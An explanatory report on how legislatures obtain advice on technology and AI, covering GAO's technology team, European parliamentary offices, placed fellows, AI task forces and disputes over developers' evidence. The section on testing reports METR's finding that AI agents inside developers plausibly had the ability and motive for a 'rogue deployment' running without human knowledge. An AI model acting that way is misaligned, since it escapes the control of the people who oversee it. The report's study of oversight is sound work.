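Opponents of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment say Congress already has a substitute in the technology team at its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Several European parliaments have run technology offices for decades. Non-profits lend engineers to American legislators, and since 2023 governments have set up bodies to study AI.

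Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what legislators did differently because of advice from any of these bodies. Output counts show only how much a body produces, and user satisfaction shows only what its readers think of it. The closest substitutes are the trials that matched researchers with congressional offices and the study of expert witnesses after 1995.

### GAO's technology team

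GAO began assessing technologies in 2002 and had completed 16 assessments by 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. That year GAO created a dedicated team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff. The Brennan Center for Justice reports that the team had 157 by August 2023.

A committee's chair or senior minority member normally requests a technology assessment from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO staff then review the research, interview people in the field and convene 15 to 25 outside experts, who advise on the scope and later review the draft. The process takes one to two years. GAO also offers quicker consultations, including comments on draft bills, in as little as 24 hours, and its *Science and Technology* (2025) reports more than 90 of them in 2024.

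GAO's latest budget request gives no separate cost for the team, but it allows a rough estimate. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, puts GAO's total budget for 2026 at $903 million and its staff at 3,353:

$903 million / 3,353 ≈ $269,000 per person

157 × $269,000 ≈ $42 million a year

If the team is still the size it was in 2023 and costs the average amount per head, Congress spends about as much on the team as it once spent on the Office of Technology Assessment, adjusted for inflation. But the team also audits federal science programmes, so only part of the money pays for technology assessment.

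Brown, GAO's acting head, lists 44 assessments since 2019, including unfinished ones. Eight have AI in their titles. She also reports that all of GAO's work produced $62.7 billion in financial benefits in 2025. That figure mostly reflects savings from audits, so it is a poor measure of the value of an assessment that explains fusion energy and lists policy options.

### The 2019 review

Congress ordered an outside review of its scientific advice in 2018. The result was the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), which a five-member panel published nine months after GAO formed its new team. The panel's staff interviewed 127 people, including members of Congress, congressional aides and former employees of the Office of Technology Assessment.

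Some users consulted for the review thought GAO's technology assessments were good, while others found them shallower than those of the former Office of Technology Assessment. They did not agree on how to measure an assessment's quality or on what a good one should achieve, so the review is evidence of user satisfaction rather than of quality.

It was more definite about what was missing. No agency took responsibility for "horizon scanning", which means looking for technologies that may need a law in a few years. The panel also found modest gaps in personal consultation, in contacts with outside experts and in reports that take between one month and a year. It scored three remedies by how hard each would be to set up (feasibility), how likely it was to last (viability) and how well it would meet Congress's needs (desirability):

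| Remedy | Feasibility | Viability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service | High | High | Medium |
| Create a new agency | Medium | Low | High |
| Strengthen both and add a small advisory office | Medium | High | High |

The panel recommended the combination in the last row. The panel's scores deserve some caution because the "high" for desirability rests on its assumption that a new agency would perform well. The Congressional Research Service, one of the agencies under review, also held the contract for the study, as Congress had instructed.

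The low score for viability has a better basis. Congress could pass laws without a new agency's reports, as it could without the old office's, so the panel thought the new agency would be as easy to abolish.

The panel also argued that more advice would achieve little unless Congress could absorb it. It wanted every major committee to have at least one scientific adviser, whom the new advisory office would help recruit and pay for. Congress has not created that office, though one of the bills the biotechnology commission outlined in July 2026 would establish a similar adviser.

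### Can auditors assess the future?

Sceptics told the panel that auditing and technology assessment need different habits of thought. An auditor compares what an agency did with a standard, while someone assessing gene editing has to imagine several possible futures and say what Congress might do about each.

An outside evaluation of GAO's first assessment, on biometrics at the border, had raised this problem years earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* quotes the evaluation as saying that GAO "did a very good job" and as warning about combining "two necessarily different cultures". The foundation adds that the team works inside a cautious bureaucracy and has no hiring powers or budget line of its own.

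GAO replies that it has changed before. It began in 1921 by checking payment vouchers and started evaluating whole programmes in the 1970s. By 2019, 48 per cent of its technology assessment staff had doctorates in science or technology. The review found no basic conflict between auditing and technology assessment, but expected GAO to need time to earn a reputation among scientists.

Being part of a large agency gives GAO's technology team some political protection. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* warned that proposed cuts put about 2,200 GAO jobs at risk and could eliminate technology assessment. Congress instead kept GAO's 2026 appropriation at the previous year's $811.9 million. GAO still expects its workforce in 2027 to be about 10 per cent smaller than at the end of 2024. Because the technology team has no budget line of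 its own, it could shrink gradually without Congress voting on the cuts.

Congressional aides seem to trust support agencies. The Brennan Center cites a study in which even the most ideological aides trusted these agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their views. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) calls the passage of a complex technology bill a victory for GAO's team. This is only an anecdote, and members had many other advisers and reasons to vote for the bill.

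The team is less useful to junior members. They can read its reports and ask for briefings, but GAO reserves most new studies for committee leaders.

### Offices in Britain, Germany and France

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with charitable money, and Parliament now funds it. A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists oversees its work. Its main product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages that outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students write many of these during placements of about three months. Research councils or learned societies usually fund the placements, so Parliament gets specialist work at little cost.

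Rose, Kenny and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the use of evidence in legislatures*, used surveys, interviews and observation to study how people in the British Parliament use evidence. Members and staff counted many things besides academic research as evidence, and they wanted it to be credible, relevant, timely and easy to follow. Several of the researchers had worked for the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which gave them good access but also a stake in the findings. The study helps explain why POST keeps its briefings short, but it did not test whether those briefings change what MPs know or do.

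The German Bundestag has contracted a research institute in Karlsruhe to run its technology assessment office, TAB, since 1990, under a renewable contract. The Bundestag's research committee chooses the subjects, and the parties try to agree on them. The institute's researchers write each report, and the committee accepts it before publication. Agreement between the parties makes it hard for any of them to use the office against the others, but it also lengthens studies that already take a year or more.

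In France, legislators conduct the studies themselves. Parliament created its office, OPECST, in 1983, and the members are 18 deputies and 18 senators. One or more of them lead each study, question experts and sign the report, with help from a small staff and a scientific council.

The best-known case concerns nuclear waste. In 1990 the deputy Christian Bataille wrote the office's report on it, after protests had stopped work at possible burial sites. He then steered a law through the National Assembly that required 15 years of research on three ways of handling the waste before Parliament chose between them. At least one legislator who shaped that law had therefore spent months studying the problem. But a politician who writes a technical report also has party and constituency interests, and readers may find it hard to separate their influence from the science.

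All three offices have outlived the American one, which suggests that their parliaments value them. Their survival is weak evidence of influence, because an inexpensive office that offends nobody can last a long time without changing many votes.

### Technologists on loan

TechCongress, an American non-profit, has placed engineers and computer scientists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year. The member or committee directs their work, but TechCongress pays them, so an office can get a specialist without spending its staff budget.

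The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress* collected the views of more than 140 people, including former members, aides, scientists and lobbyists. They praised fellows as translators and "reality checkers". This is evidence of user satisfaction, and some of it comes from technologists who would benefit from more such jobs, but the praise is understandable because fellows can correct mistakes quickly. If an aide drafts a clause requiring a company to hand over messages it has no key to read, a fellow at the next desk can explain the problem that same afternoon. A committee might wait a year to get the same correction from a technology assessment.

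When a fellow leaves, the office loses the fellow's knowledge. The Belfer Center therefore recommends permanent jobs for technologists as well as more fellowships. Nobody seems to have compared the bills of offices that got a fellow with those of similar offices that applied but didn't get one, though the comparison would be fairly easy.

### Who receives advice on AI

In autumn 2023 Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine private forums on AI for senators. The more than 150 guests included company heads, academics, union leaders and civil rights advocates. At the first forum, senators listened to the heads of the largest technology companies but could not question them aloud. In May 2024 the four organisers published a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research. The discussions and the roadmap are outputs and don't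 measure what senators understood, and because the forums were private, there is no transcript to judge it by.

Many American states have considered AI task forces. Guam has created one, according to the Kansas Health Institute (2026). A legislator chairs it, with a government technology official as deputy, and its final proposals are due 18 to 20 months after its first meeting. If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developers could by then need only a fifteenth to a twentieth of the computing power to match a model that was at the frontier when the task force first met.

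A bill in Hawaii would create a council in the executive branch, made up of 13 officials, four legislators and seven people chosen by the governor. A bill in Alaska would create a body of seven legislators and no experts. That body was to report by 31 January 2026 and disband two days later, but the legislature had not passed the bill by mid-February. None of these three bodies could make or enforce rules.

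The *International AI Safety Report* reviews published research for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. The report is open to any legislator, but it makes no policy recommendations and legislatures cannot commission chapters. Its editors thought the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, so they released two shorter updates in late 2025 before the second edition came out in February 2026.

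Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the European Commission and national regulators. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, and the Commission then decides what to do. The European Parliament helped write the Act but does not direct the panel.

Britain's AI Security Institute also serves a government. It grew out of a taskforce that ministers set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and its staff test advanced models, mostly with the developers' voluntary cooperation. A parliamentary committee cannot order these tests. In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) that it had invited the institute to give evidence alongside the companies. One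 of its proposed questions was whether the law should require safety tests before release.

The entries below are judgements based on how each body works:

| Body | Serves | Speed | Independence | Closeness to members | Survival of political change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's team | Congress | A day to two years | Strong | Mainly committee leaders | Good so far, inside a large agency |
| POST | UK Parliament | Months | Strong | Fairly close | Running since 1989 |
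| TAB | Bundestag | Often over a year | Strong | Mainly one committee | Running since 1990 |
| OPECST | French Parliament | Months to years | Limited, since politicians write the reports | Members do the work | Running since 1983 |
| Placed fellows | Individual offices | Immediate | Depends on who pays | Closest of all | Fragile, since fellows leave and donors change their minds |
| State task forces | Legislatures or governors | Months to two years | Varies | Often include members | Usually temporary |
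| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments | Yearly, with updates | Strong | Distant | Depends on continued government support |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission and regulators | Can send an alert at any time | Strong on paper | Distant | Protected by law |
| AI Security Institute | British ministers | Weeks, if developers cooperate | Independent of companies except for access | Distant | Survived the 2024 change of government |

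The bodies closest to legislators tend to be the fastest, but they have the fewest protections against political or donor influence. The bodies that know most about the newest AI models work for governments, so a legislature that wants to check a minister's claims about AI may have to rely on experts who report to that minister.

### What testing adds to reading

Wendy Hall told a Commons committee that Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model contained a lot of hype. Members could not have checked her claim by reading published research, which mostly describes older models, so someone had to test the new one.

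A tester gives the model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, along with the tools it would need, and records whether it succeeds. One success shows that the model can do the task. Failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails all of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about once in every 20 tests:

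0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

A criminal can make far more than 20 attempts. A test may also use worse tools or less computing power than a real attacker would. Legislators should therefore give more weight to a report that a model did something dangerous than to a report that it did not.

Testing can also cover models that the public has never used. In the first half of 2026 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the non-profit concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This does not mean that they had done so. A review of published papers could have explained why this might happen one day, but not shown what unreleased models could already do.

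### Dependence on industry

The Brennan Center worries that Congress relies so heavily on technology companies to explain AI that it may fail to pass effective rules those companies oppose. The industry's influence can also come through apparently neutral channels. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a respected scientific association. These fellows may give excellent and honest advice, but senators need to know who funds the fellows to judge that advice.

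Advisers also move between government and industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied that officials had agreed safeguards in August, including that Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford resigned as chair in September, four days after his new job was announced, and agreed to stay until November for the handover.

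Nobody has shown that Clifford gave biased advice. Few people understand the most advanced models, and AI companies want to hire many of those who do. A rule that barred anyone with industry ties from advising legislators would exclude most people who have recently built or tested such a model.

Developers also know things that outsiders cannot work out for themselves. Only Anthropic, for example, knows how its researchers use its unreleased models, how often those models misbehave and how fast the next one is improving. A committee that refuses to listen to the company will know less about all three. It is sensible to have an independent reviewer check the company's claims, but the quality of that check depends on what the company lets the reviewer see and publish.

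### Access to developers' evidence

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also read a private version of the company's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement suggests that a tester can depend on a company for access and still criticise it.

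The main study had a more serious limit because the agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

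METR said much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Without the missing evidence, legislators cannot check whether another expert would have drawn a different conclusion from the same data.

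On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

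Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day. He accepted the reasons for keeping the material from the public but argued that they did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December and wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions has merit, since research methods that speed up one company would probably speed up its rivals, and Byrne himself is worried about the pace of progress. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material is dangerous rather than only commercially valuable. The committee could judge that for itself if it read the material in confidence, though this would carry some risk of a leak.

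The committee would also need someone who could interpret the evidence, which METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read. POST or a specialist adviser might help if the company let them see it. Commons committees have a formal power to send for documents but few practical means of enforcing it, especially against a foreign company. The EU has gone further by giving the Commission legal powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. The EU's scientific panel can help the Commission use these powers, which the European Parliament does not have.
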